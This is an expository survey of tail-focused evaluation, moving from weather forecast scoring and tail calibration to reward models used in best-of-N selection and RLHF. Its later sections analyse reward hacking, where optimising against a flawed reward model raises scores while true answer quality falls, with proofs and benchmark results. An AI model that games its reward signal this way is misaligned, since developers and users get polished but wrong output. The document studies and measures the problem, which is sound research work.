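*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that skipping the weighting and scoring only the days on which something extreme happened can be badly misleading. In its simulation, a third of the variance in the outcome is predictable and the rest is random. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. A second forecaster always gives the overall distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

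| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has the best score on the highest outcomes because those outcomes were partly due to luck. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast was centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which was slightly closer. A score computed only on the highest outcomes leaves out the extremist's large errors on ordinary days. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters who know they will be judged only after a disaster have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

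Multiplying each score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same effect. If only the highest 5% of outcomes count, a forecaster scores best by predicting as though only those outcomes could happen. Lerch and colleagues find no such problem with selecting cases by the forecast, such as all days given at least a 20% chance of heavy rain. An evaluator can also safely select cases by the input, since that choice doesn't depend on the outcome.

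The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The best of four models had a CRPS of 0.292 for the current quarter, against 0.330 for the simplest model. In the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the simplest model scored slightly better, at 0.654 against 0.659. A similar restriction made all four models look worse at forecasting inflation for the current quarter than for three quarters ahead.

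Researchers may have made this mistake with AI weather models too. In earlier tests, models that give a single forecast underestimated record heat, and the error grew as temperatures rose further above the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that such models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so even a perfect forecast of that average would look too low on days that turned out to be extreme. They used all eligible days in 2022 to score AI models that forecast full distributions, and these models beat the leading physics-based system on record heat at almost every lead time.

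Threshold-weighted scores avoid this problem but, like log loss on rare events, they favour forecasts that underestimate extremes when none occur in the test set. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a forecast that was half right about the tail with one whose tail was much too light. As the threshold rose, tests using these scores increasingly favoured the worse forecast.

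### How a wrong tail can score almost perfectly

A good average score does not guarantee a good forecast of the tail, even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper scoring rule whose expected scores are finite. One distribution has a heavier tail than another if it reaches higher values, or if its probability of exceeding t, divided by the other's, grows without limit as t rises. If the possible forecasts include one with a heavier tail than the true distribution, and every mixture of the two, then forecasts with the wrong tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best possible.

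Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes come from G, with lower scores better. The proof takes the true distribution G and a heavier-tailed distribution H, and works as follows:

1. Mix a small share λ of H into the truth, to get the forecast F_λ = (1 − λ)G + λH.
2. Compare the tails. The forecast's probability of exceeding t, divided by the true one, is (1 − λ) plus λ times the ratio for H. That ratio grows without limit, so the tail is wrong for every λ above zero. (If H reaches values that G cannot, the forecast does too.)
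3. Imagine that outcomes came from F_λ. Because the score is proper, S(F_λ, F_λ) ≤ S(G, F_λ).
4. Split both sides into outcomes from G and outcomes from H: (1 − λ)S(F_λ, G) + λS(F_λ, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H).
5. Properness also means that S(F_λ, H) is at least S(H, H). Substitute this and rearrange:

S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

The last bracket doesn't depend on λ. As λ shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero, but the tail stays wrong.

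Suppose daily rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm. A forecaster gives this distribution 99% weight and gives the other 1% to a distribution with the same mean but a heavier tail, whose probability of exceeding t mm is (1 + t/10)⁻³.

| Rainfall above | True probability | Forecast probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 1 in 55 | 1 in 54 |
| 50 mm | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
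| 100 mm | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 133,000 |

This forecast makes 100 mm of rain about 3,600 times too likely, yet its expected CRPS is only 0.000005 mm above the best possible value of 2.5 mm. The excess depends on the squared gap between the distributions, so it would be the same if the mixture were the true distribution and the forecaster left out the heavy part. Days with 100 mm of rain would then be about 3,600 times more common than forecast.

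Brehmer and Strokorb also rule out a score for the tail index, a number that describes how slowly the probability of exceeding t falls as t grows. A mixture has the tail index of its heaviest-tailed component. Suppose the answer "light" had a better expected score when the light-tailed distribution G is true, and "heavy" had a better one when the heavy-tailed distribution H is true. As the share of H in a mixture of the two rises from 0 to 1, the expected scores of the two answers must be equal at some share in between. But "heavy" is the right answer for every share above zero, so its expected score would have to be strictly better there.

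### What the theorem leaves open

Proper scores can still rank imperfect forecasts. Under the CRPS, any particular wrong forecast has a worse expected score than the true distribution, and enough data would reveal the difference. But no single sample size is large enough for every possible λ.

The Brier score can also assess forecasts at a fixed threshold, such as the probability of more than 100 mm of rain, although detecting an error may take an enormous sample. Other proper scores assess forecasts of a high quantile, such as the level that rainfall exceeds on 1% of days. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses scores that assess such a quantile together with the average outcome beyond it. The theorem concerns what happens beyond every threshold, which doesn't matter for many practical decisions.

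Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that the result is only a weak reason to avoid using scores for extremes. The same mixing trick works for the variance, since mixing in a tiny share of a very spread-out distribution can give a forecast any variance while barely changing its score. They add that if the number of observations times λ is small, no method can distinguish the mixture from the truth. They are right that this is a general limit on what data can show, but it means that someone who needs to know about the far tail needs assumptions about how the tail continues as well as a good score.

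*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that using many scores at once doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a collection of scores always separates the true distribution from every heavier-tailed forecast by some minimum amount. If any of those heavier-tailed distributions were the truth instead, forecasting the original distribution would carry an unlimited worst-case penalty. Such a collection could show whether a tail was right, but it would be of little use for ranking forecasts that were all somewhat wrong.

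### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the calibration of the tail directly. They choose a high threshold t and first compare how often outcomes exceed it with how often the forecasts implied they would:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ [1 − F_i(t)]

F_i is the forecast for case i, and the sum covers all cases, whether or not the outcome was extreme. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts made extremes too rare. The second check concerns their size. For each outcome y_i above t, calculate

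z_i = [F_i(y_i) − F_i(t)] / [1 − F_i(t)]

The value z is the forecast probability that rainfall, if it exceeds t, will be no more than the amount that fell. For example, if t is 10 mm, the forecast gives a 4% chance of more than 10 mm and a 1% chance of more than 15 mm, and exactly 15 mm falls, then z is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. If the forecasts are right about how far rainfall exceeds t, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too light.

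A forecast is tail calibrated if both checks hold in the limit, as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. Both are necessary. For example, a forecaster who doubled every probability above t would pass the check on size but have an occurrence ratio of 0.5.

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to predict an even spread from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The standard check is whether the values F_i(y_i), the forecast probabilities of an outcome no greater than the one observed, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. These forecasts pass because the two errors cancel. Yet 10% of outcomes exceed 0.9, while the average forecast probability of this is 30%.

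Errors can also cancel within the tail. A forecaster who randomly gives each extreme event either half or one and a half times its true probability has an occurrence ratio of 1. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, chosen by information available beforehand.

### Rainfall and record heat

Allen and colleagues applied their checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They statistically corrected the output of a physics-based system in two ways, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. Both versions seemed well calibrated overall, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better. But its tail was much too light, and the extreme value version did far better there, so choosing by CRPS would have meant picking the wrong forecast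 for floods.

The evidence for the extreme value version is more mixed than that summary suggests. About 2,400, 800 and 400 observations exceeded the thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, respectively. Tests rejected the forecast sizes at the two lower thresholds, with p-values of 0.00 and 0.01, but not at 15 mm, where the p-value was 0.83. The fit may have improved further into the tail, but the test at 15 mm also had a sixth as many observations as the test at 5 mm, which made an error harder to detect. The test of frequency gave p-values of 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 at the three thresholds. All these tests assume independent observations, but neighbouring stations often get the same storm.

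With 400 independent exceedances, the occurrence ratio has a standard error of about 5%. If the event happens once in 1,000 cases, collecting 400 exceedances would take about 400,000 cases. A higher threshold is more relevant to the far tail but leaves less data, so these checks can't certify the limit either. Extreme value theory allows extrapolation because, for many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a known family of curves. Using it at 15 mm assumes that this threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold.

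Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, used the same approach on global land temperatures in 2022. They compared a leading physics-based system, a statistically corrected version of it, and two AI models. These are the results for forecasts three days ahead:

| Forecast | Improvement in CRPS | Improvement in Brier score for records | Occurrence ratio for records |
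|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 0.97 |

The correction improved both scores, including the one for records, but forecasts that had underestimated the chance of records now overestimated it. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution used in the correction had too heavy a tail for record temperatures.

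Some researchers now try to correct forecast errors in the tails as well as measure them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) builds tail calibration checks into training, and *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) adjusts forecasts after training.

Even the reference data for record heat are uncertain. Two standard datasets of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases, but share only 317,268. Both AI models clearly beat the physics-based system on one dataset, but had worse Brier scores for records at some lead times on the other. When Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better.

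## Reward models used to pick the best of many answers

In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The reward model's highest scores therefore matter most. The method needs no further training and usually improves results, but it can select a bad answer that the reward model badly overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the winning scores keep rising as N grows but true reward falls.

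An average over all answers can hide this problem completely. Suppose every question has 16 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A reward model scores each right answer 1, 15 of the wrong answers 0, and the last wrong answer 1.01. Its scores correlate with correctness at 0.94, and it scores the right answer higher in 94% of right–wrong pairs. But best-of-32 always picks the wrong answer that scored 1.01.

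Viola (2026) proves in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that, with K candidate answers per question, a correlation of r guarantees nothing about which answers are chosen unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. For 32 answers, r must exceed 0.95. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real reward models fail.

### The value of best-of-N

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-N through quantiles. An answer's quantile u is the share of the language model's possible answers to the same prompt that score lower. Write Q(u) for the average true reward of answers at quantile u, and V_N for the average true reward of the winner. Then

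V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

The proof takes three steps:

1. All N answers have the same chance of winning. V_N is therefore N times the average true reward of any one of them, counted as zero when that answer loses.
2. An answer at quantile u outscores one other random answer with probability u, and all N − 1 others with probability u^(N−1).
3. A random answer is equally likely to fall at any quantile, so averaging Q(u)u^(N−1) over u and multiplying by N gives the formula.

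The factor N u^(N−1) is the density of the winner's quantile. The winner is above the 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. A fault in the top 1% of answers therefore affects about half of choices at N = 64, although it barely changes an average over all answers.

A similar formula gives the benefit of one more answer:

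V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here u^N is the chance that all N existing answers lie below quantile u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one lies above it. A new answer changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the result then changes by Q at the new answer's quantile minus Q at the old winner's. If Q never falls, the integrand is never negative, so adding answers can't lower V_N.

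The values of N at risk depend on where the downturn occurs. The weight u^N(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), the 80th percentile for N = 4 and about the 98th for N = 64. Gui and colleagues also prove that V_N never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, a developer who knows V_N can stop at the first N where another answer doesn't help.

Gui and colleagues build on the set-up in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which states that V_N changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. That claim is too strong. Suppose answers are right only if their reward-model scores lie between the 30th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. Best-of-N is then right 60% of the time at N = 1, 72% at N = 2, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000. The result holds when Q changes direction at most once.

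### Why the kind of error matters

Whether Q starts to fall depends on the reward model's errors. In a simple example, half of all answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus a random error. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right, for four kinds of error.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | Gaussian, twice as wide for wrong answers |
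|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73% | 62% | about 0% |
| 20 | about 100% | 73% | 55% | about 0% |

A wrong answer needs an error one unit larger than a right answer does to reach the same score. With Gaussian errors of equal width, an error of 8 is about 1,800 times rarer than an error of 7, so an answer that scores 8 is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large it already is, so the chance that a high-scoring answer is right levels off at 73%. Heavy-tailed errors of 19 and 20 are almost equally common, so a score of 20 is little evidence of whether the answer is right.

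Gui and colleagues prove a general version for any bounded true reward with an independent error. How V_N behaves as N grows depends on how fast the logarithm of the error's density falls in the far tail. If that rate grows without limit, as with Gaussian errors, V_N approaches the highest possible true reward. If it settles at a constant, as with Laplace errors, V_N levels off above the average true reward of a randomly chosen answer. If it shrinks to zero, as with heavy-tailed errors, V_N returns to that average. In the heavy-tailed example above, the best N is 11.

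If even a tiny share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, V_N returns to the average as N grows, because nearly all the most extreme scores then come from the heavy-tailed errors. The proof that no average score can certify a forecast's tail used a similar mixture.

In simulations with N up to 512, Gui and colleagues found that V_N peaked and then fell for the four heaviest-tailed error distributions they tried. When scores correlated more strongly with true reward, the peak came at a larger N, but V_N still fell afterward. For the heaviest-tailed errors, the peak moved from N = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to N = 32 at 0.95.

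Gaussian errors are no longer safe if they are largest for bad answers. In the table's last column, a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 67% of the time, but wrong answers get nearly all the highest scores. In general, as N grows, V_N approaches the true reward of whichever answers have the most variable scores, even if those are the worst answers.

Gui and colleagues simulated this case with true rewards spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, so that random choice averages zero. The reward model's errors were about seven times as wide for the worst answers as for the best. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and true reward, V_N peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at N = 512, which put it below random choice. With a correlation of 0.8, it peaked at N = 32 and fell by 0.60, although the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, V_N didn't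 decline up to N = 512.

### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues measure the top of the curve with tail excess, the average true reward of the highest-scoring answers minus the average for all answers:

tail excess = [1/(1 − τ)] ∫_τ¹ [Q(u) − μ] du

Here μ is the average true reward, and τ is the cutoff for the highest-scoring answers, so τ = 0.9 selects the top tenth. A negative value means these answers are worse than average.

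Suppose two reward models, A and B, score the same ten answers, five of which are right. In the table, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Rank by score (10 is highest) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models score the right answer higher in 20 of the 25 right–wrong pairs, so both have a rank accuracy of 80%. For the top tenth, which is a single answer here, A's tail excess is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and B's is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

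An evaluator can calculate best-of-N exactly from such a ranking. If N of the K answers are drawn at random, the answer with rank j wins with probability C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the right answers gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 67% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
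| Model B | 50% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The models tie at N = 2 because a choice between two answers depends only on rank accuracy. With more answers, A's single error at the top matters more and more, while B's error at the bottom stops mattering.

The result depends on how wide a band the evaluator chooses. A's tail excess is 0 for the top two answers and +0.17 for the top three, so a wide band can hide a fault at the very top. A narrow band gives a noisier estimate because it contains fewer answers.

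### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

To see how often real reward models fail this way, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The data contain 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task, written by four chatbots. The five tasks are mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general exam questions, Python programming (MBPP+) and following precise instructions. Thirteen reward models, most of them from 2024, scored the answers, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

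Gui and colleagues calculated tail excess for the top four of the 32 answers. It was negative in six pairs, all of them on the programming task:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |
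| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |

For four of these models, the best N was 1, so picking a program at random beat using the reward model with any larger N. Nemotron was among them despite having 340 billion parameters. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall.

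Tail excess was positive for all 13 models on the other four tasks, so an average over the five tasks would give the programming failures only a fifth of the weight. Pooling the programming results also hides differences between the chatbots that wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also had positive tail excess for some chatbots and negative for others.

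The wrong programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them had valid syntax and a description of what the function did. These are correlations, so they don't show that the reward models were responding to polish.

### A controlled test on mathematics

In a more controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Four reward models scored these answers, once with the problem and once without it. Because the answers stayed the same, any change in best-of-N results had to come from the scores.

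When the reward models were given the problem, none showed a statistically clear decline. When the problem was withheld, the Tulu-3 8B reward model's accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The model's tail excess for the top 1% of answers fell from +0.054 to −0.031.

Two further tests suggest that the explanation is more complicated than the missing problem alone. The answer-only version had also moved the answer into the user's message, where the question normally goes. Gui and colleagues restored the usual format and replaced each problem with a placeholder or a different problem.

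| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N tested | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer | 74% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Answer only, in the user's message | 58% | −0.031 | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Wrong problem and answer | 61% | +0.023 | 16 | 1.0 point (not significant) |

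The format change therefore probably contributed to the failure. The same answer-only format caused no clear decline for the other three reward models, or for any of the four on GSM8K, a set of easier math problems.

### Capping N

A developer who finds negative tail excess can limit N for that task. Gui and colleagues tested this on the PPE data by splitting the prompts for each of the 65 pairs in half. If tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the N that worked best there and measured its accuracy on the other half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated this.

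The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over the 65 pairs (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68) compared with always using N = 32. Nearly all of the gain came from the six pairs with negative tail excess, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. The gains for Eurus, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron remained significant after a correction for testing many pairs.

A softer method did about as well as the hard cap. It picks at random from all 32 answers, with higher-ranked answers more likely to be picked, and uses half the prompts to decide how strongly to favour them. It gained 0.68 points over all pairs and 9.2 points on the six failing pairs. The main benefit came from relying less on the reward model where it was failing, which both methods do.

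### Rank accuracy predicted the failures too

An evaluator might be able to find these failures without tail excess, by measuring ordinary rank accuracy separately for each task. All six failing reward models had a rank accuracy between 39% and 54% on programming, where guessing would get 50%.

Gui and colleagues tested this directly. Each of the 65 pairs gave two tests, one for each half of the prompts, and in nine of the 130 tests a cap reliably improved accuracy on the held-out half. They measured how well each statistic, calculated on the other half, separated those nine from the rest. Tail excess had an AUROC of 0.983, and rank accuracy had 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data don't show that tail excess is better.

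Two other results support rank accuracy as a measure of reward models. In a separate audit of the same PPE data, Viola found that pairwise accuracy best predicted how much true reward was lost in best-of-32 selection. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-N performance. The correlation was lower for some tasks, including factual questions from PopQA and an instruction-following test.

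Tail excess still provides information that rank accuracy can't. It separates the invented models A and B, which have the same rank accuracy but opposite results at N = 10. It also helps a developer work out which values of N are at risk, since the top eighth of answers matters most around N = 8 and the top hundredth around N = 100. Gui and colleagues add that tail excess stays the same when the scores are rescaled without changing their order, but so does rank accuracy.

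Rank accuracy is a good first check if it is measured for each task. Tail excess is most useful for a reward model that passes that check and will choose among many answers.

### Larger pools and newer reward models

The PPE results apply only up to N = 32, the number of answers per prompt. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top share δ of answers, their values of V_N differ by at most Nδ times the range of true reward. A fault confined to the top 1 in 100,000 answers can change accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points at N = 32, but by up to 63 points at N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove that for any results up to N = K, there is another Q that gives almost identical results up to K but makes V_N return to the average as N grows further. Results from K answers per prompt therefore can't show that a larger N is safe.

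Newer reward models seem to do better at moderate values of N. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested eight new models with up to 8 billion parameters on the same five PPE tasks. Accuracy kept improving with N for every model on every task, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the science questions. An older Skywork model was among the six that failed on programming. These curves are averages over prompts, though, so accuracy could still decline on some prompts.

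In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) looked for such declines with several recent reward models. They used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model. The table shows best-of-N accuracy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for all pairs and for those where they identified reward hacking.

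| N | All combinations | Combinations with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| 512 | 37.3% | 16.1% |
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 14.2% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 4.9% |

Overall accuracy rises throughout, while accuracy on the selected combinations falls sharply. Tests that stopped at N = 512 would have found no problem in either group. However, the drop is exaggerated because the combinations were selected for falling accuracy. At N = 8,192, the highest-scoring answer in the pool of 10,000 is picked more than half the time, so the selection partly favors combinations where that one answer was wrong.

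Yano and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. In 71% of the cases they examined, right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers had more variable scores. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at around

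N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

This number varies greatly. With answers from Llama 3 8B, the paper's average scores give an N* of roughly 20 for a reward model called RAMO on GSM8K, and several thousand or more for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH. The scores in both cases were skewed towards low values, so the Gaussian formula only roughly describes the highest scores.

The formula also suggests a way to choose N without knowing which answers are right, whereas calculating tail excess requires that knowledge. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping Gaussian curves to the scores as they arrive, assume that the curve with the higher mean represents right answers, and stop once N passes the estimated N*. With the Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 answers, this raised accuracy on the combinations with reward hacking from 4.9% to 8.6%. It left overall accuracy almost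 unchanged, at 39.4%, and reduced sampling by 28%. In 11% of cases, the assumption was wrong because wrong answers had the higher average score.

The method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also uses only the scores. For each prompt, it estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is, and it favours the top-scoring answers less strongly when the tail is heavy. It outperformed fixed selection rules in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

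Scores alone can't always reveal the problem, because the invented models A and B could give the same ten scores and differ only in which answers got them. In the PPE data, a simple measure of the top scores' spread had an area under the curve of 0.355 for predicting where a cap would help, which is worse than guessing. Hsu and colleagues' method needs scores on a scale with a known maximum, so Gui and colleagues couldn't test it on these data.

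## Reward models used as a training signal

Best-of-N chooses among answers that a language model already gives, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself. The language model writes answers to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the language model can frequently give answers that it almost never gave before RLHF.

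Developers usually subtract a penalty to limit the change. If π₀ is the starting model, π the trained model and U the reward model's score, training tries to maximise

E_π[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trained model to the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should keep the trained model's answers similar to those on which the reward model learned to judge. The best possible result of this training has a simple form:

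π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(U(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 10 points above all the others. With β = 1, its weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its share of answers rises from 0.01% to 69%. A test set of 1,000 pairs written by the starting model has an 82% chance of not containing this answer.

That change has a divergence of 5.7 nats. For comparison, best-of-N has a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which follows from the density of the winner's quantile in the previous section. This is 3.2 nats for N = 64 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

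### Test pairs and trained answers

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs, but when the reward model is used to train a language model, it scores only that model's answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for use with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. The training pairs came from Pythia-2.8B, from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, or from a mixture of the two. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the pairs and provided the true reward.

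The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was right on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by Pythia. The one trained only on Pythia's answers was right on 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of Pythia pairs. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would favour the first model, even though it was worse at judging Pythia's answers, which it would have to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly as a training signal and tended to cause reward hacking.

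Even the accuracy on Pythia's answers applies only to the start of training, because the answers that the reward model has to score change as the language model changes.

### Why heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether the penalty can prevent reward hacking. Its score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

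Their main theorem is that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some model has an average score as high as anyone likes and a divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. Assume for simplicity that the starting model's average score is zero. The proof works as follows:

1. Choose a high score t and a constant c. Let q be the starting model's probability of giving an answer that scores above t.
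2. Raise that probability to c/t by making all these answers more likely by the same factor. Make all other answers less likely in proportion.
3. A share c/t of answers now scores above t, so the average score is at least about c.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.
5. Build a language model that gives these answers. The change to each answer's probability depends only on its score, so the divergence between the two sets of answers equals the divergence between the two sets of scores. A model that picks each next token (a word or part of one) with the probability it has in the reweighted texts will produce exactly those texts.

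The table shows the divergence needed when c = 10, for three distributions of the starting model's scores. The probability of exceeding t is t⁻³ in the first and e⁻ᵗ in the second. The third is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Each change adds between 10 and 15 to the average score.

| Score t | Share of answers raised above t | Power law (nats) | Exponential (nats) | Normal (nats) |
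|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Under the power law, the change takes less divergence as the answers get more extreme. For the normal distribution, shifting all the scores to gain 10 points takes less divergence than that change, but it still takes 50 nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average of a normal distribution by at most 0.2.

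The true reward gains nothing in the limit if it is light-tailed under the starting model. In that case, for small enough positive s,

E_π[V] ≤ [KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀(e^(sV))] / s

Since V averages zero at the start, a suitable choice of s makes both this bound and the divergence go to zero. The score can therefore grow without limit while the average true reward ends up no higher than it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

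The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, it is more likely that the score and the divergence both grow, in which case the true reward may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, as some developers do. Making rare bad answers more extreme can then raise the average score without increasing the divergence, while improving ordinary answers uses some of the divergence allowed.

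Capping the reward rules out arbitrarily high scores, but it can also misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for the size of very large gains or losses.

### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Training weights outputs by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the error doesn't affect how training reweights the true reward.

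They state this for light tails in general, but it holds only for tails thinner than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. With Laplace errors, the training objective has no maximum once β falls below the scale of the errors, and the average true reward may have risen only a little by then. Best-of-N has a similar limit, since its true reward levels off under Laplace errors.

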